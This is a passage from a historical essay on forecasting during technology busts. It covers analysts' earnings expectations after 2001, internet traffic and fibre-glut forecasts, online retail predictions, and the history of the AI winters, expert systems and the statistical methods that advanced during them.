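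From 2001 to 2003, analysts were slow to give up their optimism. McKinsey's *Prophets and profits* noted that in September 2001, with S&P 500 earnings on course to fall about 8% that year, analysts still expected growth of more than 15% over the next two years. In February 2002, they forecast growth of 14.4% a year for the next three to five years, according to Lang and Ross (2002) in *U.S. Market Comment*, a report from the investment adviser Cambridge Associates. Analysts had sharply cut their forecasts for the first half of 2002 and moved the recovery to the second half. They expected information technology companies' third-quarter earnings to be 163% higher than a year earlier, partly because earnings had been so low then. But Lang and Ross thought even the forecasts for the market as a whole were too strong; earnings growth had averaged 6% a year since 1927.

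Brown (2003) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Analysts still coming up rosy* that the long-term forecast for the S&P 500 had fallen from 15% in mid-2000 to 12% by January 2003, three months after the Nasdaq's low. Analysts expected 82 of the index's 91 technology companies to increase their earnings by more than 10% a year, and 18 of them by more than 20%.

These figures come from several compilers and may not match the index that Bordalo and colleagues built. Taken at face value, they imply that the crash brought analysts from unusual optimism down to roughly their normal level, which is itself high. Refinitiv, a financial data company, puts the long-run average of these forecasts at 12.5%, compared with 6.5% growth for the American economy before adjusting for inflation. Bordalo and colleagues also saw some excess optimism in their own average of 12.2%, because the most favoured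 companies still did worse than the least favoured when LTG was at that level. If the relationship they estimated is a straight line, that gap would close only when LTG fell to about 11%.

Brown was too harsh in calling the analysts' optimism "delusional". McKinsey's *Equity analysts* found that 2003 to 2006 were among the rare years when forecasts of S&P 500 earnings were accurate, because strong economic growth let profits catch up with the forecasts. McKinsey tracked forecasts for particular years, whereas Brown wrote about growth over three to five years. Neither shows whether technology companies did as well as the rest. But anyone who took the crash as proof that double-digit growth was unrealistic would have been more wrong about the next few years than the analysts were.

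The evidence for undue optimism is therefore stronger than the evidence for undue pessimism, at least in a technology bust. The statistical work shows that analysts overreact in general, but it fits a single relationship to good and bad news together and does not separately test what analysts believe after a technology crash. In the one such crash with these data, the clearest errors were the very high forecasts at the peak and the belief in 2002 that share prices would recover within three years. The best sign of excessive gloom is the low point of Gallup's index in early 2003, which reflected the views of private investors, not of analysts who followed the companies.

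### Do beliefs move prices, or do required returns?

Many economists would explain the same events without assuming that investors made an error. A share price can fall because investors demand a higher return. If people become more afraid of risk in a slump, they will buy shares only at prices low enough to offer high expected returns, which they then earn. On this view, the recovery after 2008 was a reward for taking risk and does not show that anyone had been too pessimistic.

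The surveys are a serious problem for this explanation, because rational investors who required a high return would also expect one. Greenwood and Shleifer found that investors expected lower returns after prices had fallen. From 1998 to 2000, Gallup also asked people for the lowest return they would accept. Their answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the returns they expected, so the boom's high prices did not come with the low required returns that the theory needs.

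Bordalo and colleagues add that a change in required returns cannot explain why analysts make predictable mistakes in LTG, which is a forecast of earnings. Analysts may, however, work backwards from share prices and put down whatever growth would justify them, in which case LTG would also reflect any change in required returns contained in the price. But past earnings growth helped to predict revisions to LTG after Bordalo and colleagues controlled for share returns. LTG also continued to predict returns after they controlled for prices relative to dividends or earnings, and after they controlled for three standard measures of required returns.

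They then tested the best-known evidence for changing required returns, which is that high prices relative to dividends predict low returns. They removed from each period's returns the part associated with revisions to LTG and errors in it. This shrank the price-dividend ratio's predictive effect on five-year returns to about a fifth of its original size. The effect should have stayed the same if it had reflected only rational changes in required returns.

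This is strong evidence that mistaken beliefs matter, but it does not rule out a role for required returns. The price-dividend ratio alone accounts for 48% of the variation in five-year returns, and adding LTG raises this only to 52%. Bordalo and colleagues expected a small gain because prices already reflect investors' beliefs about growth. One measure of required returns, based on option prices, also improved the predictions when they added it to LTG.

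In Greenwood and Shleifer's model, high returns after a fall in prices can reflect both compensation for risk and mistaken expectations. Some investors expect recent price movements to continue, while others buy when shares are cheap. After a fall, the first group sells, and the second buys those shares only if the price is low enough to compensate for the risk. The buyers then earn high returns on average, and the sellers are wrong to expect prices to keep falling.

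### From forecasts to investment

Errors about profits can also affect how much companies build. A companion paper, *Long-Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024), tracked American business investment after changes in LTG. When LTG rose by one standard deviation, investment relative to the existing capital stock grew about 3 percentage points faster over the next year. Two years after the rise, it was growing about 2.6 points more slowly than it otherwise would have been.

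The predictable part of analysts' errors accounted for all of that reversal. Where LTG had been so high that disappointment was likely, investment later fell, and after three to five years it was lower than it would have been without the burst of optimism. The pattern also held when Bordalo and colleagues compared companies within the same period, which removes the effect of economy-wide events such as the collapse of the dot-com boom. Their company-level measure of investment includes knowledge and other intangible capital as well as buildings and equipment.

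They do not claim to have proved that beliefs cause investment cycles. Changes in LTG came before changes in investment much more reliably than the reverse, but analysts may have been responding to something that companies saw too. If the link is causal, an overreaction among people who study only profits can reduce spending on a technology that is still improving. The effect on the pace of innovation would depend on how much the work relies on outside money.

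## The internet after the dot-com and telecom crash

Odlyzko and Coffman estimated that internet traffic roughly doubled each year during the internet boom, but executives, analysts and officials kept repeating the false claim that it was doubling every three or four months. Reed Hundt, a former head of the American telecommunications regulator, wrote that data traffic in 1999 "was doubling every 90 days". James Crowe, who ran the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that such growth proved fibre supply could not keep up with demand. Odlyzko collected these statements in *Internet growth* and found no hard data behind them.

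Anyone with a calculator could have checked the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would grow 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. American backbones, the trunk lines of the internet, carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so they would have had to carry about 250 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculated that even with 500 million internet users in the world, each would have had to account for about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits a second, and they typically went online for less than an hour a day.

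Internet traffic had once doubled about every 100 days. By Coffman and Odlyzko's estimates, monthly traffic rose from 16 terabytes in December 1994 to about 1,500 in December 1996, close to a hundredfold in two years. Growth then fell back to its earlier rate, but people kept quoting the old figure, even after share prices had collapsed. Odlyzko's *Comments on the Larry Roberts and Caspian Networks study of Internet traffic* cites a report that the investment bank CIBC issued in June 2001. The report's title page put the doubling time at 100 days, which implies growth of more than twelvefold a year, but two charts in the report showed traffic growing only slightly faster than twofold a year.

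In *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, Odlyzko describes asking network engineers what they had believed during the boom. Those at large carriers were mostly sure by the late 1990s that the claim of tenfold annual traffic growth was false, but they did not contradict it in public. Several felt loyalty to a small profession, and the claim also helped in internal fights over budgets. At the end of 2000, managers of AT&T's internet business were still repeating it to customers. Odlyzko convinced them that traffic only doubled each year. He was surprised that many of them were disappointed, because AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold, so the lower figure meant that the company was gaining market share.

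### Five hundred times the capacity

Companies built networks for the imagined traffic. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) compares supply with demand on American long-distance networks between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. The number of miles of fibre grew about fivefold. Engineers had also found ways to send many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own stream of data, which raised the capacity of a fibre about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold.

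Even if internet traffic doubled every year, and so grew sixteenfold in four years, total use of long-distance bandwidth would grow almost exactly fourfold. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of that bandwidth. Voice calls used 45% and were growing by 10% a year, while private lines and other data services used the remaining 45% and were growing by 40% a year. Odlyzko concluded that the industry had mistakenly assumed an astronomical growth rate for the internet and then compounded the error by applying that rate to the whole network.

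A hundredfold improvement in transmission turned the extra fibre into a glut and made the bust worse for the companies that owned it. Five times the fibre would have been a reasonable match for four times the demand if the capacity of each fibre had stayed at its 1997 level. But by late 2002, a single fibre with the best equipment could carry 800 gigabits a second, while traffic on all American backbones averaged about 300.

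Many in the industry believed that new capacity would create its own demand. JANET, the British university network, seemed to be an example. It doubled the capacity of its transatlantic link in May 1998, and a press release reported that usage already exceeded 80 megabits a second on the 90-megabit link. Coffman and Odlyzko found from the daily statistics that traffic had risen by less than a third. They thought that growth depended mainly on how quickly people took up new uses for the internet, and that cheap fibre did little to speed that up.

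Prices fell accordingly. InternetNews's *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* reported that the price of capacity between major American and European cities had fallen about 70% a year for three years. A line from New York to Los Angeles that cost $1.8 million a year in 2000 cost less than $150,000 in early 2002. With prices falling 70% a year, a carrier that doubled its traffic every year would have lost about 40% of its revenue each year.

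### Roberts and Odlyzko on traffic after the crash

In *The myth of Internet time*, Odlyzko observed that after the crash people had begun to dismiss the internet as the "Citizen's Band radio of the 1990s", comparing it to a two-way radio craze that had faded. He warned that opinion could easily become too pessimistic. Some financial analysts estimated that the growth of internet traffic was slowing fast, and the head of Nortel, a maker of network equipment, claimed that traffic had fallen.

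Lawrence Roberts, who had led the design of ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, took the opposite view. In 2001 he was chief technology officer of Caspian Networks, a start-up developing equipment for large carriers. He persuaded the 19 biggest American carriers to give him confidential data for April 2000, October 2000 and April 2001. Lightwave's *Internet still growing dramatically, says Caspian Networks' CTO* (2001) reported his finding that traffic was growing fourfold a year, faster than the 2.8-fold average he gave for the years since 1997. In eWeek's *The Internet Puzzle* (2001), Roberts forecast that traffic would keep quadrupling each year for several years and that carriers able to hold their market share could double their revenue annually.

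Odlyzko doubted Roberts's claim that internet traffic was growing fourfold a year. Nobody outside Caspian could inspect the data, and none of the carriers had vouched for its quality. Roberts might also have measured capacity, which had generally grown faster than traffic. He had already written in January 2000 that fourfold growth began in 1998, which would by then have produced absurdly large volumes. Roberts also said prices were halving each year, so fourfold traffic growth should have doubled carriers' revenue annually, but their internet revenue from businesses was growing by only 30% to 50% a year.

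Odlyzko conceded that Roberts could conceivably be right, and they agreed that there was no sign of a serious slowdown in the data. Roberts was open about his company Caspian's interest in the answer. In IT World Canada's *Internet alive and well, says founder*, he explained that Caspian had needed the study to decide what to build, but insisted that he was "not going to twist the numbers".

The best check on the dispute is a later series that neither man compiled, published in Cisco's *The History and Future of Internet Traffic* (2015). Cisco, an equipment maker, pieced together its yearly estimates of world traffic from several sources. World traffic roughly tripled in 2000, which falls between the two men's estimates for the United States. It then grew by a factor of 2.3 in 2001, 2 in 2002, and 1.9 in both 2003 and 2004. Between 2001 and 2004 it rose about sevenfold, compared with 8-fold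 if it had doubled every year and 64-fold if it had quadrupled every year, as Roberts forecast. Roberts may have been partly right about the year he measured, but his forecast was too high by a factor of nine within three years. The figures give no support to the claim that traffic was shrinking.

Odlyzko's forecasts were less accurate over longer periods. If American traffic had doubled every year of the decade, as he and Coffman thought plausible in July 2001, it would have reached roughly 28 million terabytes a month by December 2010. The Minnesota estimate for that month is 2.6 to 3.1 million. Because small errors in an annual growth rate compound, even 70% a year, the slowest growth they counted as doubling, would have produced about twice the actual volume.

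eWeek's *Net Slowing Down?* reported that the research firm IDC expected worldwide internet traffic to grow 93-fold between 2000 and 2005. Cisco's figures show that it grew about 24-fold. In February 2003, IDC forecast that traffic would rise 29-fold, from 180 petabits a day in 2002 to 5,175 in 2007, according to Lightwave's *IDC predicts Internet traffic will continue to double* (2003). Cisco's figures show a 13-fold rise over that period. The second forecast was much closer but still too high, so the crash had not made IDC too cautious.

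### When would the spare fibre fill up?

In March 2001, the investment bank Merrill Lynch estimated that American telecommunications networks were using only about 3% of their active capacity. According to Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts*, the bank thought average use would return to about 15%, its level in the late 1980s, in roughly two years. It expected carriers to want more equipment after that.

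The consulting firm TeleChoice rejected the idea of a glut. eWeek's *Study: Fiber Glut Running Out Fast* (2001) reported that the firm had examined 22 routes between the 12 largest American cities and found 63% of them at or near capacity. TeleChoice predicted that the country would use up most of the available bandwidth on major routes within three years. In February 2002, the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) quoted Nancee Ruzicka of the Yankee Group, a research firm, as saying that some big carriers "will have exhausted their fiber within the next three years".

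TeleChoice and Merrill Lynch could both have been describing the same network correctly. A 3% average includes quiet routes and quiet hours. Lightwave reported an anecdotal estimate that data traffic could spike to 20 times its average, which would take a link averaging 3% to 60% at its busiest. The two sides also disagreed about whether to count dark fibre, which is in the ground but has no equipment to send light through it. Ruzicka's side argued that companies had laid it for future use, to avoid digging up the streets again.

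A carrier short of capacity could light unused, or "dark", fibre or put better equipment on the fibre already in use. Young (2005) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Why the Glut In Fiber Lines Remains Huge* that about 85% of American fibre was still dark in May 2005. The country was using less than 5% of its transmission capacity, about the same share as in 2001. Traffic had grown severalfold over those years, but better equipment had expanded potential capacity about as fast.

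These figures do not show whether some individual carrier ran out of fibre, as Ruzicka expected. The two percentages are also not directly comparable, because Young's 5% is a share of all potential capacity, while Merrill Lynch's 3% was a share of active capacity. Still, a glut that was as bad as ever in 2005 is hard to reconcile with forecasts that it would be gone by 2003 or 2004. Coffman and Odlyzko were also too hopeful when they wrote in 2001 that supply and demand might be in rough balance "in a few years" if traffic kept doubling.

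The pessimists judged the fibre market better. Scott Cleland, who ran the research firm Precursor Group, said it would be "years before we'll need all the capacity out there", according to *'Off-the-Scale' Fiber Glut Rocks Telecom Industry*. Financial analysts also claimed that the market would not come back for years and would then recover only gradually, according to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* OFS, a fibre manufacturer, called the analysts' assumptions inordinately pessimistic. But Communications of the ACM later reported that the industry laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the decade.

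The same list included a claim that growth in demand for bandwidth was slowing, perhaps to less than 50% a year. If the analysts meant internet traffic, they were wrong for several years, because Cisco's series shows growth of more than 85% a year until 2004. If they meant demand on the whole long-distance network, 50% would not have been a slowdown, because fourfold growth over four years is only 41% a year. An investor who confused the two could have mistaken a reasonable estimate of demand for fibre for proof that people were losing interest in the internet.

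### Online shopping

Forecasts of online retail are harder to check because forecasters defined it differently. Forrester, a research firm, counted travel bookings, which came to more than a third of its total for 2004. Jupiter, a competitor, left out travel, cars and prescription drugs. The Census Bureau includes cars but not travel.

Jupiter's forecast of online retail sales was very close. In January 2003 it expected Americans to spend $105.2 billion online in 2007, according to The Media Leader's *Jupiter Projects Healthy Growth For Online Retail Market* (2003). The Census Bureau's *E-commerce 2007* put the total at $127 billion, including $24 billion from dealers in cars and car parts. Excluding those dealers leaves $103 billion, and excluding prescription drugs as well leaves slightly less. Jupiter also expected online sales to be 5% of all retail sales, while the official share was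 3.2%. But it must have used a much smaller total for retail sales, because its own figures imply about $2.1 trillion, against the Census Bureau's $4 trillion.

In *The Web And Web Enabled Devices Will Generate $269 Billion In Sales* (2000), published before the crash was over, Forrester predicted online sales of $269 billion in 2005. That was 56% more than the $172 billion it later estimated for that year. In 2003, after the crash, Forrester predicted that sales would grow 19% a year, from $95.7 billion in 2003 to $229.9 billion in 2008. At that rate, sales would have been about $136 billion in 2005, about a fifth below Forrester's later estimate.

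Most of the second gap came from the forecast's low starting figure rather than from a swing from too much optimism to too much pessimism. Forrester (2005) reported that sales had risen 23.8% to $141.4 billion in 2004, which puts 2003 at about $114 billion, well above the starting point of the earlier forecast. Sales grew by about 23% a year from 2003 to 2005, only slightly faster than the 19% Forrester had expected.

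Odlyzko's *The myth of Internet time* argued that even a compelling new product still took around a decade to spread widely, and that the web browser was a rare exception. The boom's investors believed that the internet had compressed years of product development and consumer adoption into months, but after six years in business, Amazon sold less than 10% of the books that Americans bought. Retail as a whole also fits Odlyzko's view. Online sales grew by 23% a year between 2002 and 2007 but were still only about 3% of all retail sales in 2007.

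The table sets the dated forecasts beside what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Merrill Lynch, 2001: use of network capacity back to 15% in about two years | Under 5% of total US capacity in use in 2005 | Too high |
| Coffman and Odlyzko, July 2001: US traffic could double yearly to 2010 | Growth of 54% to 66% a year | Too high |
| Roberts, August 2001: traffic to quadruple yearly for several years | World traffic about doubled yearly to 2004 | Far too high |
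| TeleChoice, September 2001: most spare capacity on major US routes gone within three years | Glut as bad as ever in 2005 | Wrong |
| Ruzicka, February 2002: some big carriers out of fibre within three years | 85% of US fibre dark in 2005 | Probably wrong |
| Jupiter, January 2003: online retail of $105.2 billion in 2007 | About $103 billion | Right |
| IDC, February 2003: world traffic up 29-fold from 2002 to 2007 | Up 13-fold | Too high |
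| Forrester, 2003: online sales to grow 19% a year from 2003 | About 23% a year to 2005 | Slightly too low |

Most of these forecasters expected too much, even though all of them wrote after the Nasdaq began to fall. Stock analysts' profit forecasts were also too high in those years. But eight forecasts are a small sample, and the trade press had reasons to report good news. Several of the forecasters also had something to sell. Roberts's company made equipment for carriers, and TeleChoice charged $2,500 for its study. Pessimists such as Cleland spoke of "years" and gave no date, so their forecasts were harder to prove wrong.

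### Which companies survived

In *The myth of Internet time*, Odlyzko mentioned that people increasingly questioned whether Amazon could ever make a profit. The company later made its first quarterly profit.

Amazon's later success was exceptional, but many other internet companies also survived the crash. Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller calculated a 48% survival rate through 2004 among companies that had sent their business plans to one venture capital firm. They found that this rate was at least as high as those of other industries in their early years. Companies that had raised money from private investors were no more likely to survive than those that had not. They argued that too many investors had followed the same strategy of growing as fast as possible, which put too much money into too few companies and may have left the internet with too few start-ups overall.

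The study's sample leaves out businesses that never sought venture capital, which may have had quite different prospects. It also counts a company as a survivor whether it was thriving or barely trading. The study is good evidence against the belief that nearly all dot-coms failed, but investors could still have lost heavily with a 48% survival rate, especially if the most expensive companies were among those that closed.

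### Growth without a return

How optimistic a forecaster should have been in 2001 depended on the subject of the forecast. Optimism about the technology was correct, because each fibre could carry far more than before and the price of sending data was collapsing. Optimism about use was also correct, within limits, since traffic and online sales kept growing quickly, though more slowly than most forecasters expected.

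Building the networks was often unprofitable. Companies had laid some $90 billion of fibre at the height of the boom, by Young's account. *MINTS* (2009), from the University of Minnesota's traffic project, estimated that well over $100 billion was wasted on American networks. More than 60 telecommunications companies had gone bankrupt by 2002. Some failed networks, including Global Crossing, continued to operate and prolonged the glut, although many people had assumed that such networks would shut down and leave more business for the rest. In 2005, leasing a desirable fibre route cost about half as much per mile as it had in 1999 or 2000.

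The fourth object, the share price, could not recover for owners whose companies had gone through bankruptcy, because bankruptcy usually leaves shareholders with nothing. Level 3 was one of the few fibre companies to avoid it. In 2005 it was still spending more cash than it took in, and Crowe conceded that the glut persisted, though he expected conditions to improve within "quarters, not years". Customers gained the most. Banks, cable companies and universities bought or leased fibre for far less than it would have cost them in the boom.

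Even steady growth in traffic could not guarantee network owners a return. Odlyzko wrote *Threats to the Internet* when traffic was growing by 50% to 60% a year, and he pointed out that the cost of carrying a given amount of traffic was falling by about a third annually. At 50% growth the two cancel out, so competing carriers could carry 50% more data each year without earning more. By then Odlyzko thought the industry should worry more about traffic growing too slowly than too quickly.

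## AI research during the AI winters

Popular histories of artificial intelligence usually describe two AI winters, which Wikipedia's *AI winter* dates to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. The second followed a speculative bust in which sales slumped and investors stopped funding AI start-ups. The first did not follow a market crash, because governments paid for most AI research in the 1970s. Some researchers lost their funding in that decade, but it is doubtful that the field as a whole went through a winter.

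### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Machine translation lost its funding first. For about a decade, American defence and intelligence agencies had paid for research on translating Russian documents by computer. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to assess the work, and the committee published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966).

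*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) reviews a committee's 1966 report on machine translation. The committee first asked whether people who relied heavily on Russian translations might do better to learn to read Russian, which studies suggested would take 200 hours or less. It then found that the government had more translators than it needed. One agency had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. When a Georgetown University project tried to produce useful translations by computer in 1962, people had to correct the output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human help, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

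Hutchins agrees that the quality of machine translation was poor and did not justify the money. But the evidence was more mixed than the committee's summary. Of 22 translators who tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six saw little difference. The report's main text quoted at length from one who had saved no time.

Substantial American funding for machine translation then stopped for about twenty years. Several projects had closed before the committee reported, and by 1967 only a small number of American institutions still had one, according to Nelson (1967) in the journal *Science*. A few projects continued into the 1970s. Hutchins writes that the public and other scientists took the report to mean that machine translation was hopeless, and that interest in it became almost shameful. This went further than the committee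 had, since it had considered only the American government's need for translations from Russian. Its chairman, John Pierce, asked for large-scale research on language and computers because small models of language had "proved seriously deceptive".

### Lighthill's verdict

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the council was concerned that researchers were not delivering what they had promised, and said it wanted an outsider's unbiased view. In *What is science for?* (2020), Agar used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start.

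Lighthill spent two months on the subject, and the council published his survey with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He divided AI into three kinds of work. He approved of two of them, practical automation and computer models of the brain and nervous system. The third, which he called "building robots", was meant to connect the other two and included general problem-solving programs. He thought it had largely failed.

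Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion, the way possibilities multiply as a problem grows. A program that chooses among 30 options at each step faces 900 sequences after two steps and about 590 trillion after ten. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two steps further ahead. Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when people gave them detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. Chemists had done this for Dendral, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

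John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* (McCarthy) that Lighthill's scheme left out the field's main scientific aim, studying problem solving independently of brains and applications. AI researchers had also known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and much of their work aimed to control it. But McCarthy conceded that AI had been "only moderately successful" and that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how.

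The preface to the report's online edition describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders, which lasted almost a decade. The next attempt at a major British programme came in 1982.

### Was there a general winter in the 1970s?

American funding changed at about the same time, for reasons that had little to do with AI's results. In the 1960s the defence research agency ARPA reportedly outspent all the world's other funders of AI combined, and MIT and Stanford received most of the money. In 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose, because legislators worried during the Vietnam era that the military had too much power over universities. ARPA became DARPA, and its grants came with more conditions.

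The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), grew faster than ever during the supposedly worst years, from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Total ACM membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in print through the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, which the usual histories call a golden age.

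Membership figures measure interest but not funding, and people use "AI winter" to mean a decline in both. The figures also partly reflect the growth of computing. Haigh's later article in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, notes that American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, up from 2,388 a decade earlier. The number grew by about 20% a year, roughly the same rate as SIGART's membership between 1969 and 1978. AI may therefore have only kept its share of computer science, but growth that fast is still inconsistent with a winter.

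Haigh accepts that the leading laboratories may have suffered. Their researchers and graduates were the most likely to write memoirs and give keynote lectures, which could explain why people in the field remember the decade as bleak.

Many writers still give the older account. Agar cites histories by Daniel Crevier and Nils Nilsson that link Lighthill to the slowdown. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, also describe a winter in the 1970s and trace it to a 1969 critique of neural networks. They combined 16 charts of AI's ups and downs from papers, blogs and presentations. Such charts mostly record how later writers remember the period, so agreement among them adds little to the evidence from the 1970s. The losses of American translation research and British AI are better documented, but they were local.

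### How expert systems worked, and why they were expensive

Expert systems, which imitated a specialist's decisions by applying rules, drove the boom of the 1980s. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and wrote rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules that matched the facts of a case. When the system got a test case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind the mistake, consulted the specialist again and corrected the rules.

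The best-known example was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into complete specifications for its factories. It began with 480 rules. One rule, which the University of Auckland gives in near-English, helped to decide whether a disc drive could go into a particular cabinet. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

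XCON's rules had to be updated as DEC's products changed. After seven years it had about 6,200 rules, and DEC's engineers were changing roughly half of them every year. By 1989, Haigh writes, the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. DEC's estimated savings came to nearly $680,000 for each of these employees, so if the estimate was right, the system was probably still worth having. Few other companies had as much to gain. A shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages, and firms that had bought expert systems found that they needed new experts to maintain them.

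People in the field could see these limits during the boom. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) recommended writing such programs directly in the programming language Lisp, the simplest approach, when the knowledge was limited and rarely changed. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) described its system, which prepared observations for the telescope, as "one of a very few" rule-based expert systems ever to enter operation.

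Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables and reached the market at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, produced impressive prototypes, won their pioneers Turing Awards (computing's highest honour), and reached customers through start-ups with close ties to universities. But companies everywhere came to run on relational databases, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful businesses. This is probably because a database company could sell much the same program to every customer, while each use of an expert system needed its own rules, which somebody had to write and keep rewriting. An investor who looked only at the scientific pedigree of the two technologies could not have told which would last.

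### A warning from 1984

At a panel discussion in 1984, when AI was still heavily funded, the researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. The discussion was published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). In his scenario, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme would collapse because its self-driving vehicles failed, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build a new kind of computer, would make no progress. Start-ups would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything called AI.

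DARPA began Strategic Computing in 1983 on the assumption that existing methods for vision, language and expert reasoning would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. Speech recognition progressed well, but most of the other projects disappointed. Partly because of federal budget cuts, DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and then moved its computing budget towards high-performance numerical work. Start-ups that sold expert-system software or expensive workstations designed for Lisp lost their customers as the market collapsed.

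Haigh writes that the disaster took place "just as described", which is slightly too strong. AI grants became harder to get but did not disappear, and universities kept teaching the subject. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

McDermott also deserves less credit as a forecaster than people now give him, because he told the audience that he did not think this scenario, or even a milder one, was very likely. Roger Schank of Yale University came closer to explaining how a collapse could happen, by describing how disappointment with AI applications could damage unrelated research. He said large companies were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little AI training. When those groups failed to deliver, he thought, company presidents would complain to senior defence officials, and government support would suffer.

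Two other panellists were more confident. John McDermott (a different McDermott), who had designed XCON, argued that customers with false hopes would become better informed rather than turn against AI. Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly expected a shake-out among expert-system companies, but he also thought government funding would not fall and would probably increase.

### What advanced in the meantime

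Between the mid-1980s and the end of the 1990s, researchers developed several of the methods that later AI used. Most came from outside the laboratories that had led the field, and none depended on writing down an expert's rules.

Back-propagation is a way of training neural networks, which turn an input, such as an image, into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. The networks of the 1950s had a single layer of weights, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that this severely limited the patterns they could recognise. Extra layers removed the limit, but researchers needed a way to tell which weights were responsible for a mistake. Back-propagation starts from the error in the output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how much each weight contributed, and then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton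 and Ronald Williams presented it in *Nature* in 1986, when the expert-systems boom was near its height, but most of its early uses came during the AI winter that followed.

Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl of the University of California set out in a book in 1988, gave programs a sound way to reason under uncertainty. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm in 5% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive then has a probability of

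0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

of having the disease. A Bayesian network links many such facts and updates all the connected probabilities when new evidence arrives. Some expert systems had attached levels of confidence to their conclusions, but they calculated them from arbitrary rules. In Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, Haigh quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's view that leading researchers throughout the field adopted the probabilistic approach within a few years.

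Speech recognition changed in a similar way. Researchers had long assumed that a computer would need to understand language to transcribe it. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM used statistics instead. Its program estimated from a large body of text how likely each word was to follow another, and used those probabilities to choose between words that sound alike. After "thank", "you" is far more probable than "ewe". The group's biggest source of text was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending an antitrust case.

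By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe needed a night to process each sentence. In the late 1980s IBM applied the same approach to translation, with equally striking results. As processing and storage became cheaper, the method came within reach of home computers, and by the end of the 1990s people could buy usable dictation software for them. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the main American AI conference of 1994, described "remarkable success" in fully automatic translation, particularly of restricted texts such as company manuals.

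Handwriting recognition gave neural networks their first high-profile success. From the mid-1980s, Bell Labs trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, using data from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate reading postcodes. In 1996 the equipment maker NCR built the technology into banks' cheque-reading machines.

### Work under other names

Anyone who judged the field by the words "artificial intelligence" would have missed much of the research done during the AI winters. References to AI in print fell steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 they were less than a third as common as at their peak. Combined attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply after 1986, was lowest in about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s. No Turing Award from 1995 through 2010 went to work in AI.

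The declines during the AI winters were real, but relabelling made them look larger than they were. Companies kept automating decisions with encoded rules, which they called "expert systems" in the 1980s and "business logic" in the 1990s. Similar rules became central to network security. The expert-systems market collapsed, but the underlying technique survived in more modest applications.

Neural-network researchers usually described their work as machine learning or pattern recognition, partly because the winter had made "artificial intelligence" an unattractive label. Mainstream AI had also excluded neural networks years before the bust, and many of the people who worked on them came from engineering, physics or psychology. They had their own conference from 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI meeting. When the chair of the leading European AI conference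 invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee in 2011, few were interested.

IBM had never regarded Jelinek's speech project as AI, even though ARPA had classed its own speech research that way in the 1970s. Haigh argues in the lecture *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand* that the label has depended more on people, institutions and funders than on technical content. A count of AI papers or conference delegates can therefore fall because people have stopped working on a problem, renamed the work, or lost the lead to a group that never used the label. To distinguish these cases, an observer in 1995 would have had to track progress on particular tasks, for example by the share of words that a program transcribed correctly.

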